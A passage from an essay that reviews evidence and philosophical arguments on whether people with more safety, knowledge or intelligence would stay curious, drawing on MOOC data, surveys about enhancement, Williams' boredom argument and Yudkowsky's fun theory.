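Other parts of Carstensen's theory have less support. It attributes older people's greater emotional well-being to their focus on the present, but in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge several studies in which people who felt they had little time left were no happier, and sometimes less happy. These studies don't undermine the finding about goals, but they show that feeling short of time has effects the theory did not predict.

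### Free courses, books and an encyclopaedia

For many people, knowledge has never been easier to get. Since 2012, Harvard and MIT have offered free online courses on subjects from ancient Greek heroes to electronics. In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente examined six years of data from these courses. More than half of those who registered never opened the course material. In 2017–18, about 3% of participants finished a course, compared with nearly half of those who had paid for a certificate.

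The low figure is weak evidence about curiosity. A man who wants to know how vaccines work may watch three lectures, learn it and leave, as the appetite view predicts, and he will appear in the statistics as a failure. In an earlier study, Reich asked people in nine Harvard courses what they intended to do. Of those who meant to finish, 22% earned a certificate. Most of them still didn't finish, but their success rate was seven times the headline figure. The people who paid for certificates were presumably more determined from the start, and many wanted the qualification for work.

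Reading for pleasure has declined even as books have become easier to obtain. In *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years of the American Time Use Survey* (2025), Jessica Bone and colleagues analysed time-use diaries from more than 236,000 Americans. The share who read for pleasure on an average day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, though those who still read spent slightly longer on it. In Britain, the National Literacy Trust reported in 2025 that only about one in three people aged 8 to 18 enjoyed reading in their free time, the lowest figure in twenty years.

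Reading is an imperfect measure of curiosity. Many readers want a familiar kind of romance, and someone who gives up history books may listen to history podcasts instead. But if lack of access had been the main obstacle, cheap electronic books and free libraries on every phone should have led people to read more, not less.

Wikipedia reading is better evidence of curiosity because people choose each page themselves. In *Why the World Reads Wikipedia* (2019), Florian Lemmerich and colleagues compared readers of 14 language editions, using a survey and records of what people read. In-depth reading was considerably more common in countries with lower income, education and life expectancy. Dale Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied more than 480,000 users of the Wikipedia app in 50 countries or territories, distinguishing "hunters", who keep to closely related pages, from "busybodies", who jump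 between subjects. Hunters were more common where inequality in education and between the sexes was greater.

These findings don't fit the simple idea that comfort leads to deeper inquiry. But people in poorer countries may have fewer other sources, and those with a good internet connection may be unusually ambitious students. The browsing of busybodies also resembles the free exploration that Baumard expects in rich societies. Visits are an unreliable measure of curiosity, too, because people who get their answers elsewhere may be just as curious as before. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. It put this down partly to search engines that use artificial intelligence to answer questions directly, and partly to young people looking for information on video platforms.

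### How often children ask why

Jirout, Evans and Son, in *Curiosity in children across ages and contexts*, call curiosity a universal characteristic of childhood, and give the example of a five-year-old who thought for some time before asking whether her body had gravity. Most research on children's questions comes from Western countries. For *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2013), Mary Gauvain, Robert Munroe and Heidi Beebe analysed speech recorded in the late 1970s from 96 children aged three to five in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and American Samoa. These children asked for information roughly as often as Western children do, but they rarely asked for explanations.

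One interpretation is that wanting to know why things happen is partly a luxury, or a habit that Western parents teach. Another is that the children wondered why without saying so. In many communities, adults expect children to learn by watching and consider it rude to question their elders. A girl who watches her aunt mend a net may be looking for the reason behind each knot. Jirout and colleagues stress that children can search for an answer in their own thoughts, which a recording can't capture. The four communities also differed from Western families in many ways besides wealth, so the comparison can't show what richer parents or longer schooling would have changed.

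Differences between families within a country suggest that adults' answers affect children's curiosity. Katelyn Kurkul and Kathleen Corriveau (2018) compared conversations between four-year-olds and their parents in middle- and lower-income American families. Children in both groups asked similar proportions of questions about causes, but middle-income parents more often gave real explanations, while lower-income parents more often gave circular ones, such as saying that something happens because it does. In terms of Murayama's loop, a child who seldom gets a useful answer would learn to expect little reward from questions and could stop asking.

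Jirout and colleagues describe an experiment in 134 primary schools that tested whether encouragement makes children more curious. In schools chosen at random, teachers learned to encourage pupils to ask questions, challenge ideas and look for evidence. Their pupils, aged eight and nine, later offered more tokens for information from books on subjects that interested them, and remembered more of what they read. The random choice of schools makes this better evidence than comparisons between countries. It suggests that some children with enough food and safety are still less curious than they could be.

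### Weak curiosity or strong competition

Many people now have more safety, money and access to knowledge than almost anyone in history, but most free courses go unfinished and fewer people read. Perhaps most people aren't very curious, as implied by the view that they want only limited knowledge. Or perhaps they are curious but spend their time on other things, usually friends, sex, status, rest and entertainment. Companies employ skilled people to make the entertainment hard to put down.

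An example shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Imagine that one day, an hour of learning about astronomy is worth 6 to a woman, the next hour 5, the next 4, and so on. Her first hour of television is worth 10, and each further hour is worth 3 less than the one before. She always spends her next hour on whichever is worth more. With two free hours, she watches television for both. With four, she watches for two hours and then studies for two. Now suppose a streaming service becomes so good at choosing programmes that each hour of television is worth only 1 less than the one before.

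| Free hours in the day | Hours of astronomy with ordinary television | Hours of astronomy with the better service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |

She values astronomy equally in every case, but an observer who judged her curiosity by her hours of study would think it varied, because she studies for anywhere from zero to three hours a day. More free time increases her studying only after she has watched as much television as she wants, and she wants to watch more with the better service.

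Choosing videos over learning is a kind of evolutionary mismatch. Our ancestors' amusements ran out when the storyteller went to bed or everyone had heard the gossip. A taste for novelty that evolved under those limits could then lead people to explore their surroundings. People with the same taste now have an endless supply of videos, which offer something new every few seconds without requiring anyone to go anywhere or understand anything. Mismatch explanations are easy to invent, and nobody has measured how curious people were before television. But a person who spends her evening on videos could still have evolved to want knowledge.

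Entertainment also competes partly by using curiosity. A series that ends each episode with a mystery keeps people watching because they want the answer, and a headline that leaves out the one interesting fact gets them to read on for the same reason. Both create what Loewenstein calls information gaps, and these gaps are small, obvious and quick to close, so people may direct much of their curiosity at questions that lead to nothing further. If so, the unfinished courses don't show that people have little curiosity.

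One way to compare the two explanations is to remove something that competes with curiosity for people's time. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, leaving calls and texts. People spent more time seeing others in person, exercising and being in nature, so activities much older than phones can also compete with curiosity for the freed time. The result supports the idea that phones displace things people value, but it doesn't show that they mainly displace learning.

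## Would people choose to know more and think faster?

How people spend a free evening doesn't show whether they would accept better minds, but psychologists and pollsters have asked people directly. Sometimes they offered a free choice with no risks, and sometimes a pill or an operation, and people's answers depended heavily on which they were offered.

### The intelligence people would choose

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested whether people want as much of a good thing as they can get, as economists often assume. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and territories. One question was "If you could choose your level of intelligence, what level would you choose?" People could write down any IQ. A diagram beside the question labelled 100 as average, 130 as above average and 160 as exceptionally gifted. After the researchers lowered a few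 enormous answers to 228, the highest IQ on record, the average answer was about 123, which is higher than the IQ of more than nine people in ten.

The researchers also asked how long people would like to live. The median choice was 90 years if they aged normally and 120 if a magic pill kept them young. With the pill, 29% wanted to live forever. On scales from 0 to 100 for happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem, people typically chose between 70 and 80. More than a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted only happiness and no sadness.

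Hornsey and colleagues expected people to choose less in what they called holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. In China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, the average ideal IQ was 118, compared with 127 elsewhere. But in a second study of 5,650 people in 27 countries, the averages were much closer, at 125 and 128. South Koreans chose the lowest levels of happiness, health and the other scaled goods of any country, but the third-highest IQ. The gap in lifespan was more consistent. In both studies, the median with the pill was 100 years in the holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.

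These results are good evidence that not everyone wants the maximum, but weaker evidence that people want only a little more intelligence. An IQ score compares a person with other people. If everybody's abilities doubled, psychologists would recalibrate the tests and the average would still be 100. Someone who asks for 200 is therefore asking to be cleverer than everyone she will ever meet, and people might want much better minds without the loneliness that could bring. The labels on the diagram may also have made 130 look like a sensible answer. The researchers did not report how intelligent people thought they already were, so we don't know how much improvement each person wanted.

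The answers about lifespan suggest another reason for caution. Some people who chose 90 years chose more when the pill removed old age, so 90 years was not all the life they wanted. People who chose an IQ of 120 may likewise have been rejecting something they associate with genius rather than greater intelligence itself.

A median can also be misleading when a sample is divided. In Peru, the median answer for lifespan with the pill was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second. This can happen when nearly half of a sample writes "forever" or a huge number, because a few more such answers then raise the median a lot. Peruvians may be divided, rather than generally moderate, with some wanting a little more life and others wanting no limit.

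### Brain implants

A brain implant is a more concrete offer than a wish, but it appeals to fewer people. In 2016 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people about a computer chip that surgeons might one day implant to give healthy people a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information". The news agency UPI (2016) reported that 66% would not want this and 32% would. About five years later, Pew asked about a chip that would let people process information better. *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 78% said they would not want one and 20% said they would. The wording had changed, so these figures don't prove that Americans had become more reluctant.

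Many of people's objections were about harm. Nearly eight in ten thought people would start using the chips before anyone fully understood the effects on health. About half expected hackers to get at people's information often, and a similar share expected unwanted changes to the brain. Most thought the chips would widen the gap between rich and poor, and 63% agreed that the idea was meddling with nature. People also doubted the benefit, with only 24% thinking that widespread use of the chips would improve decisions.

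Americans were much more favourable when the chip was a treatment. Pew Research Center found that 64% supported implants to treat mental decline in old age, so most did not object to brain implants in themselves. But only 25% favoured a chip that would let people search the internet by thought, and 42% opposed it.

In February 2024 the polling company YouGov asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider having a chip in their brain. Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*, reported that 20% would consider it, but the question as she described it did not mention any benefit to thinking. The table shows her figures and the average ideal IQs from the 27-country study for the five countries with both.

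| Country | Average ideal IQ | Would consider a brain chip |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 134 | 11% |
| Britain | 132 | 11% |
| Indonesia | 129 | 35% |
| Poland | 124 | 20% |
| India | 120 | 38% |

Americans wanted the highest IQ of all 27 nationalities and Indians the lowest, but Indians were more than three times as likely to say they would consider the chip. Five countries are too few to establish a pattern, and YouGov's Indian sample was urban. Still, the mismatch between the two columns suggests that willingness to have a chip is not a good measure of how much people want to be cleverer.

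A more recent survey, in Switzerland, covered implants, links between brains and computers, and wearable devices. Frascaria, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies*, found that 67% of 1,078 people in 2025 had never heard of these technologies. The researchers asked only the 260 people who had heard of them but did not use them whether they intended to start, and 21 had a strong intention. Another 96 people said they already used such technology, but some of them apparently meant pacemakers.

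Frascaria and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their attitudes and readiness to adopt the technology. The keenest group saw almost as much risk as the most sceptical, with average ratings of 3.4 and 4.0 on a five-point scale. These two groups differed far more over benefits, which the keenest rated at 3.0 and the most sceptical at 1.6. This suggests that fear is not the only thing that keeps people from wanting better minds. But the benefits question was about what the technology could do, so people who gave low scores may doubt that it would work, even if they would like a better memory.

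### Who accepts enhancement, and of what

Men are keener than women in all these polls, and very religious Americans are especially opposed to brain chips. In Switzerland, younger people were more open to the technology, while education and income made little consistent difference. Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues (2023) surveyed 257 people for *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* and found that younger people and science-fiction enthusiasts were more accepting of enhancement. Neither tested nor self-estimated intelligence predicted acceptance. This suggests that people don't mainly want enhancement to make up for a slow mind, since those with lower scores should then have been keener.

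People are also more willing to enhance some traits than others. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (*Preferences for psychological enhancements*, 2008) asked healthy young people about drugs to improve their own minds. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as being at ease in company, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they ranked reflexes, rote memory, wakefulness, foreign languages and mathematics as the least fundamental, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most. The worry they mentioned most often was authenticity, meaning that they might no longer be themselves.

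Most of what someone would need to learn more and think faster is near the bottom of that ranking, so concern for identity is a weak explanation for refusing a better memory. It could matter more for curiosity. Motivation ranked as fairly fundamental, so someone might accept a pill that helped them remember what they read but refuse one that made them want to read more.

Learning can also threaten identity by changing what a person believes. Writing about the finding in the Overcoming Bias post *Improved Cores Unwanted*, the economist Robin Hanson suspected, without offering data, that people are less eager to use evidence to improve beliefs that are important to their identity. If he is right, a woman whose politics are central to her life might want a quicker mind but avoid the books most likely to change her views, which would be a form of deliberate ignorance.

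The reluctance to change fundamental traits was also easy to remove. When Riis and colleagues used advertising slogans that described a drug as enabling a person's true self, people became more interested in enhancing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones. People may have feared losing themselves, and the slogans may have eased that fear. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested instead that wanting more kindness means admitting to a lack of it. The slogans would have helped with that too, because they imply that the kindness was there all along. On either explanation, the original refusals did not show that people were satisfied with their traits.

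### Stimulants for study and work

Some people already take drugs to improve their thinking. Besides coffee, they usually take prescription stimulants such as methylphenidate, a treatment for attention disorders, and modafinil, which keeps people awake. According to *Potential risk groups and psychological, psychosocial, and health behavioral predictors*, surveys in western Europe and the United States have found that 2.1% to 6.6% of the general population had used drugs for this purpose in the past year.

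Estimates of how many students use enhancers range from 1.7% to 55%. *Neuroenhancement as Instrumental Drug Use* traces the top figure to a survey of fraternity members in one place, and notes that some researchers never asked whether students took the drugs to study or to enjoy a party. Estimates also depend on what counts as an enhancer. *Pharmacological Human Enhancement* describes a survey in the canton of Zurich in which 54.5% of school students counted as users, but only 9.2% had used prescription drugs. According to *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?*, the studies with the best methods often put the figure well below 10%. From 2013 to 2016, American manufacturers made more methylphenidate and amphetamine every year than in all of the 1990s, but non-medical use on campuses did not rise similarly.

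*Prevalence Estimates for Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in Austrian University Students* cites surveys in which about 20% of scientists, surgeons and economists had ever used such drugs, compared with 5% of German workers generally. Surgeons, who work long shifts, were no less likely to have used them than scientists, so unusual curiosity may not explain the scientists' use. In a survey of 2,569 German students listed in *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students*, those in sports-related subjects were the heaviest users, at 25%. Their motive seems more likely to be performing well than knowing more.

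Low use of drugs that improve thinking is not good evidence that people are content with their minds. The available drugs help only modestly, have side effects, and are often illegal to use without a prescription. Nobody has been offered a safe pill that doubles the speed of thought. The usual definition of these drugs also leaves out coffee, a stimulant that many people drink every morning partly to be more alert.

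### What a refusal measures

Suppose that a woman would value a much better memory at 100, on whatever scale she uses to compare things. Someone offers her a way to get it that works with probability q. With probability p it harms her, and she would count that harm as a loss of L. On average, she can expect:

gain = 100q − pL

If she simply weighs up what she can expect, she should accept when this is positive. The table shows three offers.

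| Offer | Chance it works | Chance of harm | Loss if harmed | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wish | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| A brain chip | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1,000 | −20 |
| The same chip with an off switch | 0.8 | 0.1 | 300 | 50 |

She wants a better memory equally in all three cases, but she refuses the chip unless she can switch it off. A pollster who offered only the permanent chip would learn that she valued the improvement at less than 125, the value above which the expected gain is positive, but couldn't tell her apart from a neighbour who valued it at zero.

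Pew's results suggest that many people reason roughly this way. Widespread use of the chips would be more acceptable to 59% of Americans if the chips could be turned off, and to 53% if they didn't require surgery. But people can find the chips more acceptable and still not want one. Pew also asked about widespread use, which raises issues that a private choice does not.

Fairness is one of them. A student may refuse a study drug because she thinks it is cheating, but would take it if it were legal and everyone could afford it. Or she may want it only because her rivals take it. Six in ten Americans expected that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread. If they are right, an acceptance could be as misleading as a refusal, because people who had no wish to know more would get the chip to keep their jobs.

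People may also want the result but object to the method. Parents who would never give a child a drug for mathematics, for example, will pay for years of tuition. *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* reports that people are more accepting of methods that seem natural and less invasive. Research on moral enhancement, which means making people behave better, has found something similar. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an American study about an empathy programme for a 13-year-old bully, which used either a pill or a video game. On this evidence, the American public disapproves of biomedical means of moral enhancement but is open to others.

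### Judging a mind one has never had

People's honest answers may be a poor guide even when the offer is perfectly safe, because they have never experienced what is being offered. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. If having a much faster mind is similar, nobody can imagine it well enough beforehand to know whether they would like it.

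Small improvements in thinking are easier to judge than large ones. Most people have experienced mornings after good sleep and after none, and few prefer the second, so they can reasonably infer that they would like to be somewhat sharper than usual. This inference gets weaker as the improvement gets larger. Someone who thought a hundred times faster than her friends might find every conversation unbearably slow, and she couldn't have predicted that from how she felt after a good night's sleep.

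People may also refuse simply because they prefer what they are used to. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this. They suggested asking anyone who thinks more intelligence would be bad whether less would be good. Someone who rejects both is claiming that people happen to have about the best possible amount, and should explain why. Presumably, few of the people who reject the chip would choose to become slower.

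She may have a good explanation, since changing in either direction could be risky and she has built her job, marriage and friendships around the mind she has. Bostrom and Ord accepted that such reasons can be legitimate. Their test therefore shows that a refusal may have nothing to do with how clever people already are, but not that they secretly want to be cleverer.

### Small steps

A person who refuses one large change might accept the same change spread over a lifetime. If her mind became 1% faster every year, she would hardly notice each year's change, but after 70 years she would think twice as fast. Her work and friendships could adjust along the way, particularly if her friends' minds sped up too.

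*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* gives a reason why the pace of change could matter. The identity people usually fear losing is their narrative identity, the beliefs, values and traits by which they understand their own lives. These change anyway, and people can usually fit a gradual change into the story they tell about themselves. Several ethicists have argued that drastic changes to identity are a reason to stop a treatment, but mild or moderate ones need not be.

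History offers some support. The political scientist James Flynn showed that scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. At that rate, scores rise about 30 points in a century, which is roughly the gap between the average IQ and the ideal that people in most countries gave Hornsey and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because psychologists dispute how much of the rise reflects better thinking and how much reflects practice with abstract puzzles. People also accepted the probable causes of the rise, such as longer schooling and better food, one at a time and mostly for reasons other than raising intelligence.

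The internet spread in a similar way. Most Americans would not favour a chip that searched the internet by thought, but nearly all Americans carry a phone that can search it. They adopted these phones after using desktop computers, laptops and simpler phones, each a modest change from the last. A phone is also outside the body, and its owner can put it away.

A person who accepts every improvement to her mind has not necessarily chosen the mind she ends up with. After 70 years she may approve of a mind that she would have found alien at the start, like the boy who was glad at forty of the statistics he had refused to study. But she can also stop after any step. If researchers could offer people a safe improvement every year and let them refuse the next one, they could see whether most people stopped after one or two steps or kept going. The researchers could also ask those who stopped whether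 they still had questions they wanted to answer.

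## Would the questions run out?

People could stop learning while still as curious as ever if nothing worth learning were left, just as someone who never tires of crosswords has to stop if nobody sets new ones. The monkeys at Butler's window never had this problem because the laboratory kept giving them something new to see. Ordinary human lives are too short to test whether the questions would run out, so philosophers have imagined longer ones.

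### The woman who lived too long

In his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearably boring for anyone. His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a sixteenth-century emperor's physician tries an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. In Williams's telling, she stays 42 years old for 300 years, and by then everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened. She finds life joyless, refuses another dose and dies.

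Williams distinguished conditional desires from categorical ones. Conditional desires, such as wanting dinner or a painkiller, matter to a person only if she goes on living. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a symphony, gives her a reason to go on living. In his view, a person's categorical desires make up her character. If her character stays the same, in endless time she will do everything that matters to someone like her, and then can only repeat herself. If her character changes completely, she escapes boredom, but she has no reason now to look forward to a life spent on things she doesn't care about.

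That last step is doubtful if the change is gradual. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, consider a person whose desires shift little by little, so that at each stage she has something to look forward to. They think Williams could answer that some parts of a character change only through an upheaval, such as a religious conversion, that would break the link between the earlier and later person. But a ten-year-old girl can look forward to being forty, even though she will care about few of the same things by then.

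Williams also assumed that a person with a fixed character must run out of things to want. In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin object that 300 years seems far too short for that to happen, and that some people find almost everything interesting. The philosopher Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, in which a few people with unusual minds might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Choosing immortality is less risky for someone who can end it later, as Elina did when she refused the elixir.

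### Pleasures that can be repeated

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 by dividing pleasures into two kinds. Some are self-exhausting, so having them once leaves little reason to have them again. Others, such as good food, music and sex, are repeatable as long as a person has enough variety and spaces them out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who said he still loved drinking water after 62 years.

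Lamont could keep enjoying a drink because his thirst returned, but curiosity about a question doesn't return once it has been answered, so people can repeat the pleasure of finding things out only with new questions. Fischer's reply therefore gives people a reason to live forever but doesn't show that they could stay curious forever.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that new questions would be enough. He imagines someone who has done mathematics for perhaps a million years, meets a problem she has never solved, and thinks "so what?" Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that people who expect to run out of projects seem to picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, whereas people keep writing novels and new diseases keep appearing. This addresses whether problems will run out, but Kagan's worry is that new ones will stop feeling new. A doctor who has worked out how 900 viruses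 spread may study the next one only because it is killing people, and not out of curiosity. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin rightly count that as a good reason to go on living.

Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, accept that an immortal person with a fixed character would often be bored, but distinguish two kinds of boredom. Situational boredom is being tired of something after repeating it too often. Habitual boredom is disaffection with life as a whole, and brings the withdrawal and coldness that Elina felt. They argue that situational boredom need not lead to habitual boredom. The animal experiments fit this, since a rat that has lost interest in one object will eagerly sniff another.

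Tanyi and Karlander object that Williams saw boredom as a response to a life with nothing left in it, and that such a life would be impoverished however it felt. The two positions are easier to reconcile for curiosity. Tiring of one subject does little harm while there are others, so a lot depends on how many others there are.

Tanyi and Karlander reply to Williams that the desire for knowledge is open-ended. They follow the philosopher Neil Levy, who argued that people can't picture what complete knowledge would be like because they develop the tools for understanding it only as they go along. Similarly, 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) says it is hard to imagine that a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works would ever finish. But being unable to imagine an end to inquiry doesn't show that there isn't one. Tanyi and Karlander also accept that a desire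 might lose its force before anything fulfils it.

### Facts, principles and interesting questions

A curious person could run out of new facts, new principles, or questions that interest her. A botanist who finds an orchid in an unexplored valley has learned a fact. If she works out why some orchids look like bees, she has learned a principle, which explains many facts. A thousand more valleys may never have been searched for orchids, but she may not care what grows in any of them.

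Facts are the least likely to run out because events keep producing them. Tanyi and Karlander distinguish acquisitive curiosity, which drives people to collect knowledge, from observational curiosity, the wish to see what will happen next. They think observational curiosity is better suited to an endless life. A cricket follower always has another match to wonder about. But the matches wouldn't come any faster for someone who thought 100 times as fast. She would finish the books in her library in a hundredth of the time, and a day's wait for news would then feel like 100 days.

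Principles are more likely to run out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin accept that physicists might one day complete their fundamental theory, and that other sciences might be completed too, but argue that people could still apply what they knew to problems in medicine or economics and would find this interesting. Many engineers would agree, though someone who went into physics to learn what the world is made of might not.

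Mathematics can't be completed in this way. One example involves very simple computers that follow a fixed list of rules, with more rules for larger machines. Some of these machines eventually stop and others run forever. For each size, mathematicians ask for the largest number of steps a machine can take before it stops. They have proved that the answers for the five smallest sizes are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single method can produce the whole list, so however much mathematicians know, some entries will always require a new idea.

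### Whether a larger mind finds more to learn

Yudkowsky used this list, known as the Busy Beaver sequence, in a series of blog posts from 2008 and 2009 on what he called fun theory. He wanted to know whether people who lived very long lives and became much more intelligent would run out of things to enjoy. In one post, "Complex Novelty", he discussed a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to love carving table legs and has carved more than 160,000 of them. Yudkowsky thought this life lacked something important because the carver had long since stopped learning.

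Yudkowsky argued that quick learners run out of things to learn sooner. They notice earlier that two challenges are really the same, so they learn less from the second. But a mind that becomes more intelligent can also understand things it couldn't before. Humans can enjoy much more than chimpanzees can, and he thought this difference was far greater than the difference in brain size. He concluded that if people's intelligence kept growing, they would probably gain new things to learn faster than they could use them up.

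A simple example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a woman knows 50 ideas, and every combination of them gives her one question to think about. If she can hold only two ideas in mind at a time, she has 1,225 questions. The table shows how long they would last if she thought about ten a day, and if she thought twice as fast.

| Ideas she can combine at once | Possible questions | Years at 10 a day | Years at 20 a day |
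|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 63 | 32 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 580 | 290 |

If she thinks twice as fast, she runs out of questions in half the time. Being able to hold one more idea in mind gives her at least nine times as many questions to ask. If her mind improves in both ways, she gains far more questions than she uses up.

Most of these questions would be dull, however. She may not want to know how cheese, the moon and income tax are related, for example. If only one in a hundred of the five-idea questions interested her, she would finish those in less than six years at ten a day. The share that interests her might also fall as she learns, because more new questions would resemble ones she has already answered. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on interesting questions multiplying along with possible ones. The Busy Beaver sequence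 guarantees an endless supply of principles, but it doesn't show that anyone will care about them.

A growing mind could also run out of resources. In another post, "Continuous Improvement", Yudkowsky worried about what would happen if a mind needed exponentially more resources to keep its life improving. If it had to double in size every century, for example, it would grow from the mass of a human brain to the mass of the Milky Way in about 140 doublings, or 14,000 years.

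### Feeling interested and being interesting

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagined a world where technology had solved every practical problem, and asked what people there would do. He distinguished feeling bored from whether a life is actually interesting. With good enough technology, people could alter their brains to get rid of boredom, and might then be fascinated by table legs even though table legs had not become any more interesting.

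Bostrom suggested that deep discoveries become rarer even over an ordinary life. A baby learns that there is a world outside her and that things still exist when she can't see them. Nothing she learns as an adult is likely to be as fundamental. If an interesting life requires discoveries of that kind, the most interesting part of everyone's life ends before they are old enough to remember it. A civilization could also make its most important discoveries early and continue long afterward.

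This may be a fair account of what makes a life interesting from the outside, but people don't seem to choose their questions by how fundamental the answers are. The man who spent his Saturdays reading estate maps had known for decades something as fundamental as the fact that objects persist, but the shape of medieval fields still absorbed him. Curiosity could therefore survive even if there were no profound questions left to answer.

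People who could choose their interests would never run out of questions, because they could always start to care about something they had ignored. Good teachers already help people make small changes of this kind. If the changes were as large as the table-leg carver's, Williams would say that these people had escaped boredom only by becoming someone else.

### A source that could answer anything

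The supply of questions could also end suddenly if people built something that knew all the answers. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raises this possibility as a criticism of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. It argues that knowledge changes what people value, and claims that their curiosity would suffer if they no longer had to work out for themselves what they want. A commenter adds that if a machine could find out anything humanity asked it to, people would remain ignorant only by choosing not to ask. The commenter doubts that anyone could still admire a researcher for finding out how intelligence works, or value a Nobel Prize in economics, when people could get the answer by asking the machine.

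One reply in the comments is that research can be enjoyable in itself. People do crosswords even though the solution is at the back of the book, and they still play chess even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. This reply works well where people enjoy the search, but less well for someone who wants to cure a disease. She would be wrong to spend ten enjoyable years looking for a cure while patients died and one was already available.

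Another commenter is content with artificial problems because they would still include social challenges, such as art, sport and games. A machine that knew the best move in every position would not stop two friends from wanting to beat each other. But people can want to win without being curious, so this is better evidence that life could still be worth living than that people would still want to know things. Other people are also a source of questions, though. A man may wonder what his friend will do next even if a machine could predict it, particularly if his friend would resent him for asking the machine.

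Several commenters suggest that the source could stop taking requests, or agree to solve one problem only after people had solved another themselves. One of them argues that a machine built to solve human problems would see that its own existence had become one, and would make sure that no such source was available. The original critic replies that any problem left unsolved would be one that people had chosen to solve the slow way. That is true, but it matters more to some people than to others. Many hikers happily walk up a hill with a road to the top, while others would feel that the road had spoiled the walk.

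The critic's examples combine several motives. A scientist may want to know the answer, to work it out herself, and to be the first to do so. The source would give her the answer if she asked, and she could still choose to work it out herself. But she could no longer be the first to bring the world something it couldn't otherwise have had, which is the point of the Nobel Prize example. The argument is therefore strongest against the wish to be first and weakest against curiosity.

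### What happens when answers are easy to get

The psychologist Emily Liquin tested whether easier access to answers changes how much people want them. In the first experiment Liquin reports in *Ease of Access to Information Does Not Impact Curiosity*, 82 students read 40 trivia questions. Before rating their curiosity about each one, they learned whether they would have to press a key 15 or 60 times to see the answer. Pressing it 60 times took about eight seconds longer. Average curiosity about the two kinds of question differed by only 0.02 of a standard deviation.

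In the second experiment, 174 people from a wider range of ages saw 20 questions with five-letter answers. They revealed the answers one letter at a time, with either 3 or 12 key presses per letter. They rated their curiosity after the first letter, when they had already felt the effort involved. Half of them then had to continue, and the others could skip to the next question.

Among those who had to continue, curiosity was 0.07 of a standard deviation higher when the answer was easier to get, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ease clearly increased curiosity only among people who felt very sure they already knew the answer, and the increase was slight. When people could choose whether to continue, their odds of continuing were almost twice as high if the answer was easy to get, and about 14 times as high for each extra standard deviation of curiosity.

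These results count against the idea that answers become less desirable just because they are easy to get. They also suggest that a source with every answer would lead people to look up more things, without making them more or less curious about each one. People would then get through the supply of known facts faster. But Liquin compared two easy ways of getting an answer, and she notes that larger differences in effort might matter. A person with such a source could also change her habits over years, which a one-session experiment can't detect. Liquin cites the psychologist Judith Danovitch's suggestion that easy access to the internet might reduce children's curiosity.

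We can learn much less about the value of discovery from trivia questions. Somebody already knew every answer, so the participants had no chance to be the first to find one. They also pressed a key rather than working anything out, and pressing it 60 times instead of 15 didn't make the task more like research. And the experimenter supplied the questions, whereas a scientist has often spent years coming to care about hers.

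A closer test would give two groups the same hard puzzle. The experimenter would tell one group that nobody had solved it, and the other that the solution was in an envelope on the desk, which they could open at any time. If the critic is right, the second group should spend less time on the puzzle. Opening the envelope would show that people still wanted the answer, while those who kept working without opening it would show that they still cared about finding it themselves.

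## What evolved origins imply about a person who knew more and thought faster

An experiment with an envelope on the desk would test people with ordinary minds. Nobody can test a person who knows far more than anyone alive or thinks a hundred times as fast, so we have to infer what she would choose from people as they are. One approach is to start from how curiosity evolved. Another is to work out what an improved version of a person would want, as Yudkowsky proposed.

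### Fred and the two boxes

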